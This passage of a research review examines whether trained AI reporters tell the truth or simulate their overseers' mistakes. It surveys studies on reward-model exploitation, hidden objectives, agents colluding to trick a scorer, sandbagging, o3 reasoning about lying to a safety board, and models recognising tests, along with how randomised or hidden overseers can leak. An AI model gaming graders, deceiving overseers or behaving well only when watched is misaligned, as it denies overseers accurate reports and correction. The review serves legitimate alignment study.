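Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later disputed this evidence in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model saw no passage. Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three settings, without human raters, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the cuts as common practice. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have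 no time to check it.

A model that sees only a tenth of a passage usually doesn't know the right answer, so it does better by persuading the overseer, however much computation translating would take. The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about hybrids. The programming result is more relevant, although the software also truncated about a third of those prompts.

Studies of *sycophancy*, in which a model adopts a user's false opinion, look more directly at whether models find the truth first. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured, layer by layer, how strongly a model preferred the correct answer to the one the user had suggested. When the prompt contained no opinion, this preference strengthened in the middle and later layers. When the user gave an opinion, the preference shifted towards the user's answer, and the model didn't strongly prefer the correct one at any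 layer. That doesn't fit a reporter that first works out the truth and then changes its report. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), earlier studies had traced the change only to a band of layers, not to the individual components that carry the opinion.

Some of what looks like flattery may be a model treating a claim as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shifted towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user believed it, and that they sided more often with an apparently reliable source than with the user. An intervention that reduced sycophancy also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

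Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that departs from good answers because of what it believes about its evaluator. The researchers wrote a list of 52 fictional errors that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku the whole list through invented documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The model had learned a general rule of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, so it only needed to know that an error existed to exploit it. A reporter with a separate correction for each mistake would have learned only the 47. A hybrid with a general rule like this model's could exploit mistakes that the overseer never made in training.

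The researchers then trained the model to conceal its reasons and asked four teams to find them. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. Once they had found the invented documents, the teams could get the list by asking the model for everything it knew about the errors. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public version for testing other auditing methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares models' output probabilities to look for a model's training objectives. It found words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" that matched errors on the list. On Spanish text it found colour words, which matched one of the five errors held out of training. Methods like these might help with ARC's plan to remove a hybrid's tricks, but the tricks here were already written down in plain language.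 A hybrid that had learned its overseer's mistakes from labels alone might hold no such description.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied models that nobody had taught to exploit a grader, using part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, and reasoning about grading or oversight became more common in tests of ability too. After later alignment training, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in a test built around an impossible coding task. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, but the researchers can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down. Such reasoning isn't the same as exploiting the grader, since the model was sometimes wrong about what would earn reward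 and rarely succeeded in cheating during this part of training. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of a later incident, in which METR and Redwood Research found that agents in a security evaluation had worked together for days on tricking its scorer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty; for the other, they reverse the two preferences. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

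rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party doesn't − rate of *f* when the preferences are reversed

The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like the same things, and so follow the grader while trying to serve users.

In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3, before safety training, broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time. The late version broke the promise nearly 87 per cent of the time without any documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues also found that training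 gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

The researchers planted the beliefs used in these experiments, so the results don't show how well a model knows its actual grader's mistakes. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic result from ordinary training. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat, and the difference grew over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so at least some of that reward had depended on modelling the grader.

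## Randomly chosen and undisclosed overseers

A reporter can exploit an overseer's mistakes only if it can predict them. Developers might prevent this by drawing the judge of each answer at random from a known pool, so that the reporter can't predict whose mistakes to copy. They might also conceal who is in the pool and how its members judge or, more drastically, keep information about people out of the model's training. Proposals often conflate these measures, but a random draw is repeated for every answer, whereas the pool's membership and the habits of human judgment can stay the same throughout training.

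### What the draw changes

Suppose the reporter has to say how many minutes the diamond was missing from its pedestal, and training penalises the squared difference between its answer and the overseer's. The true number is T. Overseer *i* would answer T + bᵢ, where bᵢ is that overseer's systematic error. If every overseer in the pool is equally likely to judge, a reporter that answers *r* has an expected loss of

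(r − T − b̄)² + Var(b)

Here b̄ is the average of the pool's errors, and Var(b) is their variance, the average squared distance of the errors from b̄. The answer *r* appears only in the first term, so a reporter minimizes its loss by answering T + b̄, the average of the answers the pool would give. The variance adds the same amount to every reporter's loss, so it doesn't affect which reporter training favors.

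| Errors in the pool | Average error | Loss for the truth | Loss for the pool's average | Loss for copying the first overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −1, +1 | +1 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| +3, −3, 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

If three overseers have errors of +3, −1 and +1, a model that simulates their average does better than one that reports the truth by 1, which is b̄², the square of their average error. If the errors are +3, −3 and 0, no strategy does better than reporting the truth. Copying a single overseer is a bad strategy in both pools.

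The developers could get the same result without randomness by collecting all three labels and training on their average. This would remove the variance from every reporter's loss without changing the differences between reporters. The second pool protects the truth because its members err in opposite directions. The random draw only saves work, since the developers need one label per answer instead of three, but it makes the labels noisier. With a variance of 6, the average of 600 labels is typically off by about 0.1.

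Even this much depends on hiding the outcome of the draw, so every question has to look the same whoever will judge it. If the overseers in the second pool word their questions differently and the reporter can tell them apart, it can give each of them the number they would have written, for a loss of 0, while the truth still has a loss of 6.

To simulate a pool of overseers, a simulator has to model only their average, which can be simpler than any individual. If a thousand people have a thousand different quirks that cancel out, plus a shared tendency to trust clear footage, the simulator needs only the shared tendency. Training favors the translator when b̄², averaged over the training questions, is less than λ × (C_S − C_T), where C_S is now the computation needed to predict the average.

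### Acceptance, penalties and abstention

Many overseers don't write an answer of their own. They accept or reject the reporter's. Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns −c. If a share *p* of the pool would accept an answer, its expected reward is

p − c × (1 − p) = (1 + c) × p − c

An answer's expected reward rises with *p*, the chance that the overseer accepts it, whatever the penalty *c*. If a share p_T of the pool would accept the truth and p_F the falsehood, the truth leads by (1 + c) × (p_T − p_F), so it has the higher expected reward only if more of the pool would accept it. Suppose 40 per cent would accept the truth and 60 per cent the falsehood. With a penalty of 1, the truth earns −0.2 on average and the falsehood 0.2. With a penalty of 9, they earn −5 and −3, so the harsher penalty increases the falsehood's lead from 0.4 to 2.

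An option to abstain for a reward of 0 changes this, because the reporter then answers only if *p* is above c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent for a penalty *c* of 1 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. Suppose a robber has taken the diamond and faked the footage. A share *s* of the overseers can check a weight sensor under the pedestal, so they accept only "gone". The others trust the footage and accept only "safe".

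| Penalty *c* | Reporter answers "safe" | Reporter abstains | Reporter answers "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s* below 50% | never | *s* above 50% |
| 4 | *s* below 20% | *s* from 20% to 80% | *s* above 80% |
| 9 | *s* below 10% | *s* from 10% to 90% | *s* above 90% |

If 15 per cent of the pool can check the sensor, a penalty of 9 is enough to stop the lie. When the diamond really is on its pedestal, everyone accepts "safe", so the reporter still gives that answer. A SmartVault that carries out only plans marked "safe" would therefore lose little when the reporter abstains. A majority vote would remove the advantage, because the informed 15 per cent would always be outvoted. Rewarding the reporter in proportion to the share of the whole pool that accepts its answer would preserve the advantage, and a random draw gives the same expected reward with one verdict per answer.

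Abstention does not prevent tampering that fewer than 10 per cent of the overseers can detect, and it suppresses true answers that more than 10 per cent of them wrongly reject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, observed this second effect in language models trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The models received 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 on the scale used here. One judge was so strict that it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a 96 per cent chance of being right. After 120 training steps with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98 per cent of the 187 former states' capitals that it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave 94 per cent of the refused capitals correctly.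 Training on a majority vote of five judges had much the same effect, because the judges shared the same doubts about correct answers.

### How fast verdicts reveal a hidden pool

A reporter can learn how a pool of overseers judges even if its members are undisclosed, because every verdict is evidence of how often the pool accepts a given kind of answer. After 100 verdicts, an estimate of the acceptance rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points. If the pool accepts a falsehood 60 per cent of the time, that is accurate enough to suggest that the falsehood is accepted more than half the time.

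A model can pick up a pattern from even fewer. Among the 750 training questions in Yue and Vance's experiment, only twelve concerned former states whose capitals Llama answered correctly. The researchers set a grader's verdicts on those twelve by hand and kept everything else fixed. With no rejections, the trained model refused 31 per cent of new questions about former-state capitals. With four rejections it refused 85 per cent, and with twelve, 97 per cent. Llama had turned a difference of degree in the judge into a rule about a kind of question, rather than learning to simulate the judge accurately. It still refused between 62 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge.

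Errors without a pattern had a very different effect. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a wrong answer whenever a scrambled code computed from the question and the answer fell within a fixed 35 per cent of the possible values. After training, this grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, which the model had memorised, but only 35 to 36 per cent on new questions, the rate expected by chance. Unpredictable mistakes still corrupt the answers on which they occur, but the model learns nothing from them that it can apply to other questions.

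In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how many rewards a model collects from a judge's flaw before it begins to exploit that flaw. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Some of the judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Lyu and colleagues calculated each such string's *exposure*, the expected number of times it is rewarded per training step, by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model began to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure, after collecting between 234 and 804 rewards for it. The number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

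A flaw that initially earns ten rewards per step would therefore be discovered within about 80 steps, whether or not the developers had disclosed it. But a model has to produce the string before any judge can reward it. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model used any of the 14 kinds of trick, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant examples in an earlier round of training. Secrecy may work better against a model that finds flaws by accident than against one that reasons about what its grader might miss and tries it.

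Mixing in better judges should help more than secrecy. One judge in the study accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems. If that judge is pooled with nine that never accept it, the rate falls to 6.3 per cent, and the model needs about ten times as many steps to collect the same number of rewards. The model may never start to exploit the flaw, because GRPO reinforces an answer only if it does better than the alternatives, and the original model's own solutions to the harder problems were right 16.6 per cent of the time. This is the condition p_T > p_F again, and it would hold even if the model knew which judges were in the pool. Lyu and colleagues trained against one judge at a time, so the pooled case is an extrapolation. It fits their results, since models exploited flaws on the harder problems but never on an easier set that the original model solved 76.1 per cent of the time.

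### Keeping information about people from the model

One of Christiano's objections to hiding facts about people is that the labels alone reveal how the labellers see the world. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, he adds that the rest of the environment leaks information too, because anything people have made reflects the concepts they think in. For example, a SmartVault control panel with separate switches for "diamond" and "alarm" gives the predictor information about how the owner thinks of the vault. Such clues are useful to a reporter that predicts people but may not be to a direct translator. Training might then settle on something between the two. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be harmless but says he would be quite uncomfortable relying on that.

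*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay published by MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as approving of what looks good in the time available. Of all the information about people, developers would most want to hide these procedures, because a model needs them to simulate an overseer and a set of labels reveals them.

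Developers would also need to check that the model had not learned the hidden facts. Christiano considers training the model against an adversary, a second network that tries to extract those facts from the model's internal activity. This works for a fact that changes at random from one training example to the next, because the adversary can't memorise it. But facts about human psychology are the same in every example, so the adversary could memorise them, and developers can't vary them by repeating the training in a world where people think differently. If developers limit the adversary's time so that it can't learn the facts, the model may be able to store them in a form the adversary can't decode quickly enough. Christiano accepts that hiding information would break his specific arguments that simulation is easier than honesty, and he would return to the idea if other approaches failed.

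ARC makes a more modest suggestion in its list of what it would do if it were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. Developers would train some of the reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor is uncertain about what the human evaluators can do. For example, the predictor might learn only from footage recorded before the owner installed the weight sensor. A reporter built on it would have to allow for possible overseers who can check the pedestal, and this uncertainty is what made abstention attractive in the table above. The uncertainty lasts only until the labels show what the overseers can detect, and Yue and Vance's results suggest that a handful of labels can be enough to show it. ARC's list also includes labels from people who might make different mistakes and a small amount of extremely careful data. These change the pool's average error, so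 they don't depend on secrecy.

### Secret keys and secret methods

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A key is short and random, and its owner can replace it if it leaks, whereas a method is much harder to replace and an attacker can work it out over the whole time it is in use. The randomly chosen overseer is like a key, because the developers draw again for every answer. The make-up of the pool is more like a method, and training gives the model thousands of chances to infer it.

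Christiano draws the same distinction in explaining why he sometimes hopes training can become too complex for a model to predict. He imagines other machine-learning systems taking part in training, adding complexity that can grow along with the model. He compares this to hiding a secret key, or to giving the defender more computing power than the attacker.

In the theory of interactive proofs, a weak verifier can use hidden randomness to check the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs, each a set of points joined by lines, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no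 clue, and the prover can only guess. A false claim survives 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The test seems to depend entirely on secrecy, since a prover that saw the verifier's choice could repeat it.

*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) proved that secrecy isn't needed in principle, because verifiers whose coin tosses are public can check exactly the same class of statements as verifiers who keep them private. The public version has to use a different test, which *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) explains with the same example. If neither of two six-point graphs has any symmetry, shuffling them can produce 1,440 labelled graphs when the two are different, but only 720 when they are the same graph.

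The public test checks how many different shuffled graphs the originals can produce. The verifier announces a random function that assigns each labelled graph one of, say, 4,096 codes, and then a random target code. The prover has to find a shuffled graph with that code and show how to make it from one of the originals. With 1,440 candidates, a powerful prover succeeds at least 29 per cent of the time. With 720, it succeeds at most 18 per cent of the time, so the verifier can distinguish the two cases by repeating the test enough times.

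The honest prover does much more work in the public test, where it has to search for a graph with a given code, than in the private one, where it only has to recognise a graph. According to Arnon and Rothblum, the general conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any fixed power of the problem's size. Building on a result by Salil Vadhan, they show that no general conversion that treats the original protocol as a black box can avoid such an increase, even when the honest prover starts out reasonably fast. This assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that they exist.

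The equivalence between private and public coins therefore holds for a prover with unlimited computing power. A reporter's computing power is limited, and training partly favors reporters that use little of it, so the increase in the honest prover's work matters more here than the equivalence. Private coins also help very weak verifiers. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* shows that a verifier with fixed memory can check considerably more if it is allowed to hide even a constant number of coin tosses.

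These results support hiding a random choice when the test that uses it is sound. The verifier in the graph example makes no systematic errors, and the prover is allowed to know everything about its method except the coin flip. An overseer who believes faked footage has no sound test for that case, so hiding the overseer's identity only delays the reporter's discovery of the error.

### Graders that change during training

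Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested random changes to the grading. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a cheap model scoring each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model graded answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run with the full rubric, the score the stronger model gave peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the score the cheap model gave kept rising to 72 per cent.

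In the other runs, Yang and colleagues dropped a random selection of the criteria at each training step and scored all the answers to the same question on those that remained. The stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600 were as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Medical, full rubric | Medical, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
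| 8 billion | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

The gains seem to conflict with the derivation for a pool, in which a random draw adds only noise. Yang and colleagues derive nearly the same result for rubrics. If each criterion drops out with probability *f*, an answer's expected lead over the rest of its group is multiplied by 1 − *f*, and GRPO cancels that factor when it rescales the scores. But the noise is larger for some answers than for others. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by half a point on each of eight criteria. With half the criteria dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and about 0.7 for the second. Noisier scores slow training, so the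 model should take longer to learn a trick that satisfies only one criterion.

Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established the mechanism. It would explain why dropout barely changed the best score a model reached and mainly reduced the later decline. In the science runs with the largest model, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The training judge still approved many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and in the medical runs the share of such criteria fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent. Dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

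Averaging several judges had a similarly limited effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where the reward was the average judgment of four models, including the model in training. This reward rose more smoothly than a single judge's. With longer training, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems eventually fell while the average reward kept rising, as one would expect once a model has learned what raises the pool's average.

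Some developers already randomise their judges. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes software for training models that use tools, includes a judge whose prompt changes at random with every call, so that a model can't fit itself to one prompt. This judge is meant mainly for evaluation after training, because calling it for every training answer would be slow. For scoring during training, the software offers a small classifier instead, which is a fixed target even though the larger judge's prompt varies.

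### Models that recognise a test

Developers can also conceal whether anyone is judging, for instance by mixing tests with ordinary use. This works only if the model can't tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked them which were tests. The models' AUROC, based on a "this is a test" score for each transcript, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model tested scored highest.

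Measuring this ability is difficult. Questions that revealed it in one model could work badly on another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five of 20 questions separately for each model. The ordinary transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly when asked. Models' internal activations also seem to carry this information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7.

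A model that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.8 is still uncertain which it is in. For example, it might recognise 80 per cent of tests and mistake 20 per cent of ordinary conversations for tests. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would misbehave in a fifth of the tests and have about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 20 of them unnoticed. This assumes that its chance of being fooled is independent from test to test. But tests from the same benchmark often share recognisable features, so a model might recognise all the tests of one kind. On a subset of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, three leading models gave an average "this is a test" score above 0.83.

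Concealment can also lead a model to speculate about oversight. In the OpenAI study of o3, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the model reasoning about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its code and catch its workaround for the requirements. Asked to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, the model reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check them, then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. In another test, it learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment. Between the end of the training that the researchers studied and the release of o3, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about graders or oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and the share in which it deliberately did badly rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

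Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that if a model behaves well only because it believes someone is watching, it may misbehave wherever it wrongly believes nobody is. They found reasoning about graders or oversight in real use too, in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

A model can also learn about a hidden grader from documents. Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented descriptions of what graders prefer. In roughly 26,000 outputs from the model they had trained to cheat, they found only one sign that it doubted these descriptions. A developer who wants to keep a pool of overseers secret from the model would therefore also have to keep descriptions of the pool, accurate or not, out of the training data. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can undermine outside evaluations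 too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an independent evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

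## Stronger supervisors and the copying of their errors

Researchers rarely know which answers human overseers marked wrongly, so they can't count how many of those mistakes a model has copied. If a weaker model replaces the human overseers, researchers can count the copied mistakes, because they can check each of the weaker model's labels against the true answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced this method to study whether a weak supervisor can bring out what a much stronger model already knows.

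### The weak-to-strong experiment

The researchers first train a small model, the supervisor, on true labels. The supervisor then labels a fresh set of questions, and a much larger model, the student, trains on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the larger model trains on true labels instead, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

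PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In one of the experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that correctly named the object in a photograph 56.6 per cent of the time. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7 per cent, and the same student trained on true labels reached 63.7. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between AlexNet's accuracy and 63.7 per cent, a PGR of about 58 per cent. A more powerful student reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 with true ones, so it was more accurate than the first student but had a PGR of only 41.5 per cent.

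The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. In almost every pairing the student outperformed its supervisor, which is what *weak-to-strong generalization* means. How far it did so depended on the task:

| Task | Typical PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
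| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last task is training a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

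### Measuring how much the student copies

The simplest measure of copying is *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10 per cent of all questions. A more direct measure is agreement on only the questions the supervisor got wrong. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so in those cases the students had copied some of its errors.

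Much of this copying happened late in training. When the student was far larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. Burns and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that only fits the labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's held-out labels. Developers can't stop at the peak of true accuracy, because finding it requires true labels, which they lack.

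In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues also found significant overfitting, which they blame on the strong student's ability to fit wrong labels. To reduce overfitting, Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60 per cent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. Filtering can also remove the hard questions from which a strong student would learn most.

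Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to imitate it. Fitting another model's errors from limited data may be hard for pretrained models. This supports the hope that simulating an overseer takes a lot of resources, but the supervisors were small language models, and there was no particular reason for the students to have learned about them.

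### Fewer mistakes, or a smaller share copied

Giving the same student a better supervisor will usually make the student more accurate, because the supervisor makes fewer mistakes for it to copy. The student may also copy a smaller share of those mistakes, which we would expect if a stronger supervisor is harder to simulate.

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, and the student would miss 50 of them even after training on true labels. Every supervisor misses those 50 too. A supervisor's other mistakes are avoidable, meaning the student would get those questions right if trained on true labels.

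| Supervisor | Avoidable mistakes | Repeated by the student | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (70% accurate) | 250 | 100 | 85% | 60% |
| Stronger (90%), same share copied | 50 | 20 | 93% | 60% |
| Stronger (90%), smaller share copied | 50 | 5 | 94.5% | 90% |
| Stronger (90%), larger share copied | 50 | 40 | 91% | 20% |

Every stronger supervisor produces a better student, so the student's accuracy alone can't show whether it repeats a smaller share of the supervisor's avoidable mistakes. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures this, because in this example it equals one minus that share. It doesn't change if the supervisor only makes fewer mistakes for the student to copy.

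In the OpenAI experiments, PGR rose with supervisor size on the language tasks and rose substantially on chess. This suggests that students of larger supervisors copied a smaller share of the avoidable mistakes. For reward models, PGR stayed low even when student and supervisor were close in size, so a better supervisor seems to have helped mainly by making fewer mistakes for the student to copy.

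This reading calls for caution because real students also make new mistakes on questions that their supervisor got right, which lowers PGR without any copying. When the gap is only 5 points, an error of 1 point in measuring the student's accuracy also shifts PGR by 20 percentage points. Raw agreement on the supervisor's mistakes can overstate copying. A stronger supervisor's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, which the student may get wrong unaided, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. A fair measure would subtract the agreement of a student trained on true labels.

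Burns and colleagues also strengthened the supervisor in steps, a procedure called bootstrapping. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, as in the nested oversight described earlier. With two intermediate models in the chain, the largest students did much better on chess than when they learned directly from the smallest supervisor. Performance improved only slightly on the language tasks and not at all for reward models. Bootstrapping helped where PGR had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, which fits the idea that the chain works by keeping each gap small.

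### Mistakes that a student can learn

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions represented by a language model's internal features. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of these features. Each student used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The students hardly improved on their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

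The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random, about 70 of every 100 similar questions still have the right label. The student cannot distinguish the wrong labels from the right ones, so it gets the lowest loss by favouring the majority answer.

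The third version combined the two kinds of error. The labels came from a classifier that used 300 features, and the researchers randomly flipped some of them. Students ended up about as accurate as the labels had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

On the ordinary language tasks, they compared six patterns of error, each with the same number of wrong labels. When the mistakes fell on the longest questions, students learned to repeat them much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

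When Burns and colleagues added random errors to a supervisor's labels, students simulated the original labels less well, especially early in training, but became no more accurate. Random errors leave the supervisor's systematic mistakes in place, and so does drawing an overseer at random from a pool.

Stronger weight decay and dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of a network during training, didn't significantly improve the students either. There is some reason to expect weight decay to discourage simulation, but the students in these experiments were already poor at imitating their supervisors. The researchers note that such penalties might matter more for a student that could imitate its supervisor easily.

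### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the probability that the student gives to "yes", f_w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

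Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.2, and rounding turns the student's answer into 0. The loss pulls the student towards (1 − α) × 0.7. When α is 0.25, this target is 0.525, so the student moves towards its supervisor. When α is 0.75, the target is 0.175, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "no". Because α rises during training, the student follows its supervisor early on and can overrule it later.

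With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of cases, students gave the right answer more often than they agreed with the supervisor's labels they had trained on. The gains from stopping training at the ideal moment shrank from 15 points to about 5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and its rounding rule assumes that the developers know roughly how many answers should be "yes".

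The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student is already inclined to believe, so it helps only if that belief is true. To test what happens when the supervisor is trivially easy to simulate, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could then match every label by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Because the labels were unchanged, this is the study's clearest evidence that the difficulty of predicting the supervisor matters.

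### Gain and disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theoretical account of why students improve on their supervisors. They call the student's error on the supervisor's labels the *misfit*. For tasks where a model predicts a number and error is the average squared difference, they prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

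The proof is geometric. Training selects the student from a fixed set of functions by picking the one nearest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem assumes that the truth lies inside this set, though the supervisor usually lies outside it. If the set contains every mixture of its members, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality, since the errors are squared distances.

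In the simplest case, the supervisor's error splits into a part the student can express and a part it can't, called the misfit. The student copies all of the first part and none of the misfit. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.30, of which the student can express 0.10, and a more accurate supervisor has an error of 0.20, of which the student can express 0.15. The student's error is then 0.10 under the first supervisor and 0.15 under the second. The more accurate supervisor produces the worse student because the student can learn more of its errors.

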